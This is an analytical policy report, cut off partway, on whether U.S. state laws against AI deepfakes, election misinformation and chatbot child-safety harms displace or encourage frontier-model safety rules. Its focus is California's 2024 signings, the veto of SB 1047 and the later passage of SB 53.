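# Do deepfake, election and child-safety AI laws relieve pressure for frontier-model rules?

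## The two kinds of law and how to tell whether one displaces the other

American states have so far regulated artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by targeting particular harms. State lawmakers introduced their first bills on deepfakes, meaning images, video or sound that AI has generated or altered to pass for real, in 2019. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 with laws on deepfakes in political campaigns by January 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, 14 of them on companion chatbots, which simulate a sustained, humanlike relationship with the user. But only California and New York had general safety laws for developers of the most capable models at that point, with Illinois close to joining them.

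The substitution hypothesis is that passing the popular laws uses up the demand for regulation, making rules for the most capable models less likely, later or weaker. The momentum hypothesis is that the popular laws make such rules more likely, earlier or stronger. It is also possible that the two kinds of law develop independently.

### One law of each kind

A near-term harm law is a law against a harm that AI use already causes, such as sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material or chatbots that are unsafe for children. One example is California's SB 926, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 926* (2024), the law makes it a crime for an adult to intentionally create and distribute a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or of that person in a sexual act. The law applies only if a reasonable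 person would believe the image is authentic, the distributor knows or has reason to know that it will cause serious emotional distress, and the person depicted suffers that distress. A second law, SB 981, requires social media platforms to let users report sexual deepfakes of themselves, block the material while they investigate, and remove it permanently if the report proves true, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). Neither law imposes duties on the company whose model produced the image.

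Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier-model rule is a legal duty on their developers that aims to prevent catastrophic harm. The example here is California's SB 53 of 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, respond to them and guard against model theft. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

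The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

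SB 926 applies only when there is a victim, whereas SB 53 imposes duties before anyone has been harmed. This difference largely explains why the harm laws pass so easily. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) describes deepfakes as an easy target for lawmakers and reports that 301 of the 1,080 AI bills it counted that year dealt with them, and that 68 of those became law. By contrast, the policy researcher Anton Leicht writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that rules against future dangers impose their burdens early and deliver their benefits late, so hardly anyone's life gets noticeably better in the near term.

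A single bill can mix the two kinds of law. According to *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, by the advocacy group ARI, the White House tried to stop a Utah bill that combined a child-safety plan for leading AI developers with whistleblower protections and disclosures about cybersecurity threats.

### How a California bill becomes law

A California bill needs a majority in each house, which the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* puts at 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly for ordinary bills. The governor then normally has 12 days to sign or veto it, and it becomes law without a signature if he does neither. But most contested bills reach him at the end of the session, when the state constitution gives him about a month. In even-numbered years the deadline is 30 September, according to Justia's *California Constitution*. In odd-numbered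 years it is 30 days after the legislature adjourns, so he can still be deciding on bills in October.

Under this calendar, a governor decides on deepfake bills and frontier bills within the same few weeks and can weigh them as a package. In 2024, Newsom still had 465 bills to decide with four days left, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

When the governor vetoes a bill, he returns it with written objections, called the veto message. The legislature can override him with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it last did so in 1979. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had already passed both houses by more than two-thirds. Political scientists told the outlet that legislators fear retaliation against their other bills, and that some are happy to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against. A lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence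 of how much legislators would sacrifice for a bill.

After a veto, lawmakers usually try again the next session, often with a bill tailored to the governor's objections. This report uses "veto-and-revise sequence" to mean that a governor vetoes a bill, promises further work and later signs a revised bill on the same subject. Second attempts are routine on all subjects, so a frontier bill's return after a veto can be explained without deepfake laws.

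### Complements or competitors

Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that concern about AI's present harms and concern about catastrophe help each other. They argue that serious harms of both kinds require oversight at every stage, from design to changes after release, so many steps against present harms are also first steps towards regulating more advanced systems. For example, red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal toxic outputs today and dangerous knowledge in a future model. Legislators can also amend an existing law to meet a new threat instead of starting from nothing. Worry about catastrophe, in turn, brings attention and money to AI regulation in general. The professors think the difficult step is getting AI risk onto the agenda at all, and that infighting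 between the two camps makes this harder.

Tokson and colleagues' argument works well for the systemic regulation they have in mind, such as government screening of models before release. It works less well for SB 926, because no obvious amendment would turn a crime of distributing fake nude images into a duty to assess biological weapons risk. They accept that narrow rules for particular uses are also necessary, and say there is little reason to expect that addressing one risk will impede work on another. They don't test that claim, and narrow rules are the kind that legislatures have passed in large numbers.

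Other writers think the two concerns compete for attention, but many of them worry that future risks crowd out present harms, while the question here is the reverse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this worry as the "Distraction Argument", drawing on a *Nature* editorial, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher David Thorstad. According to the argument, talk of extinction lets technology executives frame the debate and draws legislators towards hypothetical dangers and away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, though they grant that some trade-offs exist. Part of their evidence is that Newsom signed deepfake bills in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. His decisions count against the claim that future risks crowd out present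 ones, but they are also what one would expect if present harms were crowding out future ones.

Leicht has argued that narrow child-safety rules could crowd out broader ones. In *AI & Child Safety*, written after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide put chatbots in the news, he warned that age gates and parental controls would take up the available political energy and gradually reduce public interest in the issue. They would also let developers shift blame for any new tragedy by saying that the safeguards worked and the child, the parents or the school got around them. He still wanted legislators to act on child safety, which he saw as a rare opportunity for broader rules on the way persuasive AI systems treat their users, but he feared that a narrow fix would waste it.

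Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* is more hopeful about the same opening. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the publication that concern for children had made safety a topic in a debate otherwise about beating China. His group preferred an early version of a California child-safety bill that would have required audits of AI products, which he compared to crash-testing a car seat. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, distinguished between regulating harms and regulating the process by which companies build products. Her distinction explains much of the disagreement between Leicht and the optimists, because lawmakers could extend an audit requirement from children's safety to other dangers but could not do the same with an age gate. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher,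 worried in the same article that a patchwork of laws for different risks would pull companies in different directions and leave gaps.

A related dispute is whether a weak frontier-model law helps or hinders a stricter one. It may make the stricter law look like a small further step, or it may let legislators ask why they need another. In a 2024 article, Leicht doubted that early pushes for binding rules had improved the chances of comprehensive legislation by 2028. He thought government institutes with technical expertise were a better investment, because they could build credibility without rallying opponents.

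### Six routes and the traces they would leave

Pressure here means the political damage a decision-maker expects from not acting, such as lost votes, hostile coverage or angry allies. A deepfake, election or child-safety law can therefore relieve pressure for a frontier-model rule even if nobody changes their mind about frontier models.

Substitution could work through political cover. A governor who has just signed several AI bills can veto another without looking idle. Evidence of this would be a veto message or press release that cites the signed laws, with the signings timed before or alongside the veto. Such evidence is suggestive at best, because a governor who had already decided on a veto would cite those laws too. Internal papers showing that the governor's staff weighed the bills as a package would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

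Harm bills could also displace frontier bills by taking up limited legislative time. Committees can hear only so many bills, and legislators and their staff can master only so many subjects. If this happens, frontier bills should die without a vote, or their sponsors should shelve them, in sessions with many harm bills. Brennen's figures for 2026 fit this explanation, with more than 100 companion-chatbot bills and only a handful on frontier models, but they would look the same if chatbot bills were simply more popular. Limited time also cannot explain the defeat of a bill that both houses passed and the governor vetoed.

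Supporters might also stop campaigning once they have won a harm law. This is fairly easy to check in California, where committee analyses name the organizations for and against each bill. The evidence would be groups that backed both kinds of law before a harm law passed and only harm laws afterwards. Groups that never backed frontier-model rules would not count, and there may be many of them. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht sees no good reason for an organization concerned about jobs, for example, to endorse a frontier-model rule when a narrower policy addresses its concern. If he is right, frontier-model rules had little support from such groups to begin with, so harm laws take little away.

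Harm laws could build momentum for frontier rules by supplying definitions and agencies that frontier laws can reuse. Evidence of this would be copied wording, cross-references, or an agency set up for a harm law that later takes on frontier duties. Copied wording is not always evidence of such influence, however. The 2024 statute in AGORA's *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) defines AI partly by how far a system can act on its own, which it calls the "level of autonomy", and California's SB 53 uses the same wording a year later. But AB 2885 supplied a general definition and did not target any harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024) also traces the language to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so the drafters of SB 53 could have taken it from there. SB 53 does not reuse a deepfake-law agency either,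 since it sends incident reports to the state's emergency office, which no deepfake law created.

Experience might also carry over, as legislators learn the subject and coalitions learn to work together. If so, the same names should recur. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2885 and later AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists a definition of AI in the same words as existing law. But a legislator already interested in AI would probably have written both bills anyway. Stronger evidence would be a newcomer who took up deepfakes first and frontier models later, or a children's group that won a law of its own and then backed a frontier bill.

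Finally, companies may get used to regulation. If they do, their letters should move from opposition to neutrality or support, and the evidence would be stronger if the letters mentioned systems built to comply with earlier laws. Such a shift could also have another cause, because according to SB 53's findings the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Opposition can also harden. Leicht expected the opponents of SB 1047, the frontier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, to be more effective the next time because they now knew one another and which attacks to use.

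### Whether, when and how strong

People who ask whether harm laws "hurt" or "help" frontier-model rules often conflate three outcomes: whether a rule passes, how soon it passes and how strict it is. Strictness depends on whom the rule covers, what it requires and what penalties it carries.

A state can gain a frontier-model rule that is later and weaker than the one first proposed. California had no such rule in 2024 and had one in 2025, which looks like momentum. Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that the rule came a year late and required less than that bill, which would suggest substitution. Both descriptions can be accurate, and neither shows that the deepfake laws affected the outcome.

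A bill's strength is the easiest outcome to overlook, because a tally of laws passed still counts a weakened bill as a success. Leicht's account of bargaining in Congress shows how a bill could be weakened. If industry cannot defeat a popular child-safety bill that also contains a few frontier provisions, it targets those provisions because they matter least to the bill's main supporters. The child-safety part then passes without them.

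### Why sequence does not show cause

Suppose a governor signs five harm laws in September and vetoes a frontier bill two weeks later. This is substitution only if he would have signed the frontier bill, or at least found it harder to veto, had the five laws never reached him. We can't observe what he would have done in that case. Claims of momentum have the same problem, since a frontier-model rule that follows a run of harm laws might have passed without them.

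Lobbying or bill design could also produce the same sequences. Leicht noted that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million, and argued that such money has little influence on issues the public cares about intensely but a good deal on issues it barely notices. In that case, harm laws would pass and frontier bills would fail even if neither affected the other. Governors also reject bills because of cost, overlap with existing agencies or drafting they dislike, so a revised bill may succeed simply because legislators fixed the text.

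AI incidents can advance both kinds of law at once. Teenage suicides drew legislators' attention to chatbots, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Frontier-model rules that passed after that announcement might seem to result from earlier chatbot laws when they were a response to Mythos.

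Federal policy also makes it harder to tell whether one kind of law displaces the other. Inaction in Congress gives states a reason to pass both kinds, which can look like momentum, while federal opposition to state rules can look like substitution. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, while President Trump's executive order of December 2025 listed child safety among the subjects on which federal law should not override the states. Brennen thinks this may have helped steer legislatures towards child safety in 2026, though he adds that the subject would probably have attracted attention anyway. On that account, federal policy causes both the growth in harm laws and the stalling of frontier bills.

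The advantage of studying California is that the same governor decided on both kinds of bill in 2024, 2025 and 2026. His general temperament and much of his political position stayed the same while the bills changed. But the lobbying, the technology and the news did not stay constant, and three sessions are very few. Other states can show whether harm laws tend to come before frontier-model rules or to stand alone. Researchers can also use survey experiments to vary what voters hear about existing laws, though they cannot vary what a governor hears.

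## California in 2024: harm bills signed, SB 1047 vetoed

When the California legislature ended its session on 31 August 2024, Governor Newsom had a month to decide on 991 bills. He estimated that about 38 of them concerned AI, according to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Fleet of Election-Related Deepfake Bills*. The most contested was SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's frontier-model bill. As the substitution hypothesis predicts, Newsom signed laws on election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes and performers' likenesses before vetoing SB 1047 on 29 September.

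### From the first signings to the veto

Newsom signed five AI bills on 17 September. He first signed two that restrict AI replicas of performers, at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers. Later that day he signed three on election deepfakes during an on-stage interview at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He acknowledged that this was a bit of a "stunt", according to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*.

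Newsom had good reason to sign the election bills in mid-September, whatever he planned to do about SB 1047. AB 2839 was an urgency measure, and its author pointed out in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024) that the general election was fewer than 50 days away. Newsom said that fake ads imitating Vice President Kamala Harris, which Elon Musk had promoted on X, prompted him to sign. The bills also built on a deepfake law he had signed in 2019.

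But Newsom compared the two kinds of bill on that stage. He called the ones he had signed that day "surgical" and worried that SB 1047 would have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, who release their software for others to use and modify. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs anti-deepfake laws* (Meyer, 2024) also quotes him as saying "I can't solve for everything" at the same appearance.

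Two days later Newsom signed the sexual-deepfake laws SB 926 and SB 981, together with SB 942, which requires developers of certain generative AI systems to mark the content those systems produce. He vetoed SB 1047 ten days later, one day before the deadline.

### What Newsom signed

On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) said Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, but it listed 18. The office did not explain the difference. It may have counted AB 1831 and SB 1381 as one bill, since both extend child pornography law to AI-generated material and the list describes them in identical words. It may also have miscounted.

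MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also lists 18 laws. It includes AB 2905, a law on AI voices in robocalls that is missing from the governor's list, and omits the privacy law AB 1008. Together, the two lists contain 19 laws. The table groups the 18 on the governor's list.

| Subject | Bills | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Political ads must disclose AI-altered content, large platforms must remove or label deceptive election material, and nobody may knowingly distribute it close to an election |
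| Sexual images | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 | Child pornography law covers AI-generated material, distributing realistic sexual deepfakes is a crime, and platforms must take them down |
| Performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Producers need consent to use replicas of dead performers, and courts will not enforce certain vague contract terms on replicas |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Providers must tell patients when AI has written clinical messages, and insurers face limits on using AI to review treatment |
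| Transparency | AB 2013, SB 942 | Developers must publish information about training data and mark AI-generated content |
| Privacy | AB 1008 | Privacy law covers personal information that AI systems store |
| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 | A state commission must consider AI literacy for the curriculum, and a working group studies AI in schools |
| Definitions | AB 2885 | State law has one definition of AI |
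| Government and infrastructure | SB 896 | The state's emergency office must analyze AI threats to infrastructure, and agencies must disclose AI use in communications |

The nine bills on elections, sexual images and performers are the clearest near-term harm laws. MultiState describes the signed bills as rules about how people use AI, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated the models themselves. That is broadly right, although AB 2013 and SB 942 place duties on developers. Neither law requires developers to find out whether their models are dangerous. Earlier that month, people in and around the AI industry had told CalMatters that the bills before the governor also did not address some of the most worrying present harms, such as discrimination by businesses and government agencies.

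*California Legislative Session Roundup* (Williams, 2024) reports that a federal judge blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, three days after the veto, because the law probably violated the First Amendment. In August 2025 the same court struck down AB 2839 and AB 2655, ruling that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

### What SB 1047 would have required

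The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to versions of those models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

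Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

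From 2026, developers would also have needed an independent audit every year. They would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

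The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages. Liability was one of the industry's main complaints. Meta and many startups told legislators that they might stop building AI or leave California if they could be held liable for what other people did with their programs.

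A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's audit rules and any changes to the computing threshold. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, including one from industry and one from the open-source community. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four.

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. In August, Wiener amended the bill substantially in response to industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the new version 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become milder. An override would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received. Most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses by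 more than two-thirds, which suggests it was politically easier to veto than most.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) refers to the signed laws twice in his veto message. Near the beginning, he thanks the legislature for "several thoughtful proposals" on "current, rapidly evolving risks", including threats to democracy, deepfakes, loss of privacy and disruption at work. Near the end, he mentions "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Both passages fit the political-cover explanation, since he had signed most of these laws before the veto.

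However, neither passage is part of Newsom's argument for the veto. He does not claim that the signed laws deal with catastrophic risk or make SB 1047 unnecessary.

Newsom's most prominent objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill's text partly supports him. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. Regulators therefore could not have extended the law to a cheap model, however dangerous it was.

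Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. This was a substantive disagreement about how to regulate AI, because under SB 1047 a developer would have had much the same duties whatever its customers did with the model, on the theory that a model able to help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever it runs. But Newsom had not embraced regulation based on use either. MultiState notes that California still had no broad law on automated decisions like Colorado's, and Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have stopped state agencies from using automated decision tools until the state had written standards for buying them.

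Newsom's demand for better evidence is his least convincing objection. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work as an example of an evidence-based approach. But SB 1047 already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and California's audit rules to be consistent with it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi also objected to Newsom's praise of the other bills for accountability and transparency, arguing that SB 1047 was itself centrally a transparency bill.

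Wiener also pointed out that the bill was criticized both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while legislators could still change the text. MultiState, which tracks state legislation and had followed the negotiations, also found the size objection puzzling, because the bill had gone through several rounds of major amendments without any report that Newsom had taken part or made his views known. The late timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the stated objections were not the whole reason for the veto.

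The message also contains a concession that fits badly with substitution. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that the state must adopt safety protocols. He rejected the view that states should leave national security risks to Washington. If he had wanted the deepfake laws to satisfy the demand for regulation, he would have been wiser to call catastrophic risk speculative, as many of the bill's opponents did. Instead he promised to work with the legislature on a replacement and announced a group of experts to advise on it, which gave supporters commitments they could hold him to.

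### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom had doubts about SB 1047 before he signed any of the 2024 deepfake bills. When reporters asked him about SB 1047 in May, he equivocated and said lawmakers had to balance the calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, according to KQED.

He was also under heavy pressure to veto. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did prominent California Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of the year, though this covered dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the attempt to recall him. These facts don't prove that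 lobbying decided the matter, but they make the veto easy to explain without the deepfake laws.

Present harms were still part of the case against the bill. In a letter of 15 August, Democratic members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren complained that SB 1047 focused on extreme or hypothetical dangers and paid little attention to "demonstrable AI risks" such as false information and deepfakes made without consent, Roll Call reported. Newsom drew the same distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks a month later. Opponents were therefore citing deepfakes against the frontier bill before Newsom had signed any deepfake law that year, and the two concerns would have competed even if the deepfake bills had died in committee.

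The best argument that the laws mattered comes from Newsom's own account of how close the decision was. He told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant this, making a veto slightly less damaging politically could have changed the outcome, and the signed laws probably did that. Fortune's (2024) report on the veto also mentioned the 17 bills that Newsom had highlighted. But politicians have reasons to appear undecided until they announce a decision, and his public remarks that month leaned against the bill. Most likely he would have vetoed SB 1047 even without the deepfake laws, but would have found the veto slightly harder to defend.

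### SB 896 as the closer substitute

One of the signed bills, SB 896 by Senator Bill Dodd, addresses part of the same danger as SB 1047. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to analyze the threats that generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties, and to give the legislature a summary. Williams describes the analysis as annual. Newsom signed the bill on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and the two decisions appear in consecutive paragraphs of his press release.

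The governor also told the emergency office, which was already working with frontier developers on risks to the energy system, to assess water infrastructure over the following year and communications soon afterwards. A legislator worried that a model might help someone attack the power grid, which SB 1047 treated as a critical harm, could see this work as a partial substitute for SB 1047, unlike a law against fake nude images.

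SB 1047 would have required developers to test their own models, add safeguards and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 896 has a state agency study the risk but does not require developers to act on the findings. It is therefore not a frontier-model rule. The legislature had sent Newsom both bills, and SB 896 put into law parts of his September 2023 executive order, so he did not invent it as a replacement for SB 1047.

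In the veto message, Newsom wrote that expert work such as the Safety Institute's guidance and his agencies' risk analyses had led to the introduction of the dozen or more bills he had signed. That is believable for SB 896, the only one his press release linked to the executive order, but it is hard to see how either would have led to the bills on performers or sexual deepfakes. By grouping the bills together, he presented a varied collection as a single program of evidence-based regulation, with SB 1047 as the exception.

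### Was Newsom tougher on AI bills?

Newsom's overall veto rate is a rough check on whether he treated AI bills differently from others. *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024) reports that he vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received in 2024, or 15.7%, and gives 15% as the average for the past decade. According to CalMatters, the rate was about 18% among bills he decided after the legislature adjourned, which is the fairer comparison because the AI package belongs to that group.

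MultiState counts 18 signed AI bills and five vetoed ones, a veto rate of 22%. Two of the vetoed bills concerned self-driving vehicles, and without them the rate falls to 14%. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) tracked a narrower group of ten privacy and AI bills, of which Newsom vetoed three, or 30%. With samples this small, adding or removing a couple of bills moves the rate from below average to above it, so the figures do not show that he vetoed AI bills as a group unusually often or unusually rarely.

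None of the vetoed bills on MultiState's list was about deepfakes. Besides SB 1047 and the two vehicle bills, Newsom vetoed SB 892 on automated decision tools and SB 1220, which would have barred state and local agencies from contracting with call centers that use AI to replace workers. This apparent preference could easily be chance. If each of the nine bills on elections, sexual images and performers had faced an independent 18% risk of a veto, he would still have had about a one-in-six chance of signing all nine.

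### The charge that the package was publicity

In *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, published by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog the day after the veto, Justin Kloczko accused the governor of advertising 17 signed bills while saying nothing about most of the technology bills he had vetoed. Besides SB 1047, Kloczko listed the two vehicle bills, a bill to protect minors' personal data (AB 1949), and a bill to make web browsers offer a universal privacy setting (AB 3048). The trade group TechNet, whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, had opposed all five bills.

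Newsom had practical objections to some of these bills. Williams reports that he thought browser developers should settle the technical questions before regulators did, and that he worried AB 1949 would force businesses to find out which customers were minors. Kloczko responded to the first point that the three browsers with nearly 90% of the market offered no universal setting. Kloczko was less reliable on SB 1047, listing Anthropic among the companies that lobbied to defeat it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had voiced support for the bill without fully endorsing it.

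Newsom also appeared willing to anger the industry. That year he signed SB 976, which restricts "addictive feeds" and night-time notifications for children, over the opposition of the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. NetChoice had already sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022, and Newsom had complained to technology executives about the lawsuit. His aides cited such laws when critics called him too slow to regulate. Two laws in the package, AB 2013 and SB 942, require AI developers to disclose information they might prefer to keep private.

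Kloczko is right about the press release, which presented the signed bills as the most comprehensive package in the nation and mentioned no technology veto except that of SB 1047. But this doesn't show that Newsom signed the bills to have something to advertise. Industry opposition is also a simpler possible explanation for the vetoes than substitution. TechNet's opposition could have contributed to all five, and most of those bills were unrelated to frontier models. The veto of AB 1949 also shows that protecting children did not guarantee a signature.

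### SAG-AFTRA's campaign for SB 1047

Harm laws could also weaken a frontier bill by satisfying its supporters. SAG-AFTRA is a good test because it wanted both kinds of law. The union was a main backer of the two performer bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836, which built on concessions it won in its 2023 strike. If winning them had reduced its interest in wider regulation, it should have stopped advocating for it after they were signed on 17 September.

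Entertainers kept pressing for SB 1047 after Newsom signed the two performer bills. According to Variety, SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while SB 1047 was before the legislature, but on 9 September it wrote to Newsom urging him to sign it. A week after he signed the performer bills, Artists for Safe AI published a letter asking him to sign SB 1047 too. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed the letter, including SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. They wrote that they were "genuinely grateful" for the two performer laws, The Verge reported, but that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone". After the veto, the union said it would continue to work for AI safety.

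The union seems to have supported SB 1047 more because of its members' experience of deepfakes than because of any law against deepfakes. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told Variety that it supported the bill because it had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". Its letter to Newsom described fake pornographic images of its members and called SB 1047 a measured first step towards protecting them and the public. The union endorsed the bill eight days before Newsom signed the performer laws, so the signing cannot have caused the endorsement. The legislature had already passed the performer bills by then, however, and the union may have felt free to turn to broader AI rules.

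Other groups concerned about present-day harms also supported the frontier bill. In a joint letter on 19 September, NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, and other organizations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which covers training data. The National Organization for Women joined youth groups and doctors at a press conference that Wiener held for SB 1047 on the day of the Dreamforce signings. In a letter to Newsom dated the same day, ParentsTogether Action (2024) complained that parents were always catching up with new threats to their children, such as social media.

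Not all of these groups had won laws of their own that month, so only SAG-AFTRA's behavior is much evidence of whether winning makes supporters ease off. That evidence covers less than two weeks, from the signing of the performer bills to the veto. The union also joined late, when Wiener could no longer change the bill and only the governor's decision remained, and the other Hollywood unions did not join.

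## From the veto to SB 53 in 2025

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and both aim to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7, a wider margin than SB 1047's 48 to 16, which suggests that the deepfake and election laws of 2024 had not satisfied the demand for AI regulation. But SB 53 is a much weaker law, so the 2024 laws may still have affected how strong a bill Wiener could pass.

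### The expert group and its report

The group Newsom promised in 2024 became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom asked them for "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. In his veto message, he had said SB 1047 lacked such an analysis.

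The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes it at length. The group argued that developers know the most about their models' risks and should share that knowledge with policymakers and outside experts. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also favored a system that would require developers to report incidents and allow users to report them.

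The report suggested protecting whistleblowers who expose dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy. According to the committee, it also emphasized independent evaluation of developers' safety protocols.

The experts were more cautious about which companies a law should cover. They advised against relying on a single threshold and wanted the state to be able to replace the measures it used altogether as the technology changed. They also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

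### How SB 53 grew and shrank

In spring 2025, SB 53 was a modest bill containing whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*. SB 1047 had included both, but the industry had objected most to other parts of that bill. The committee received no timely opposition to SB 53, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0.

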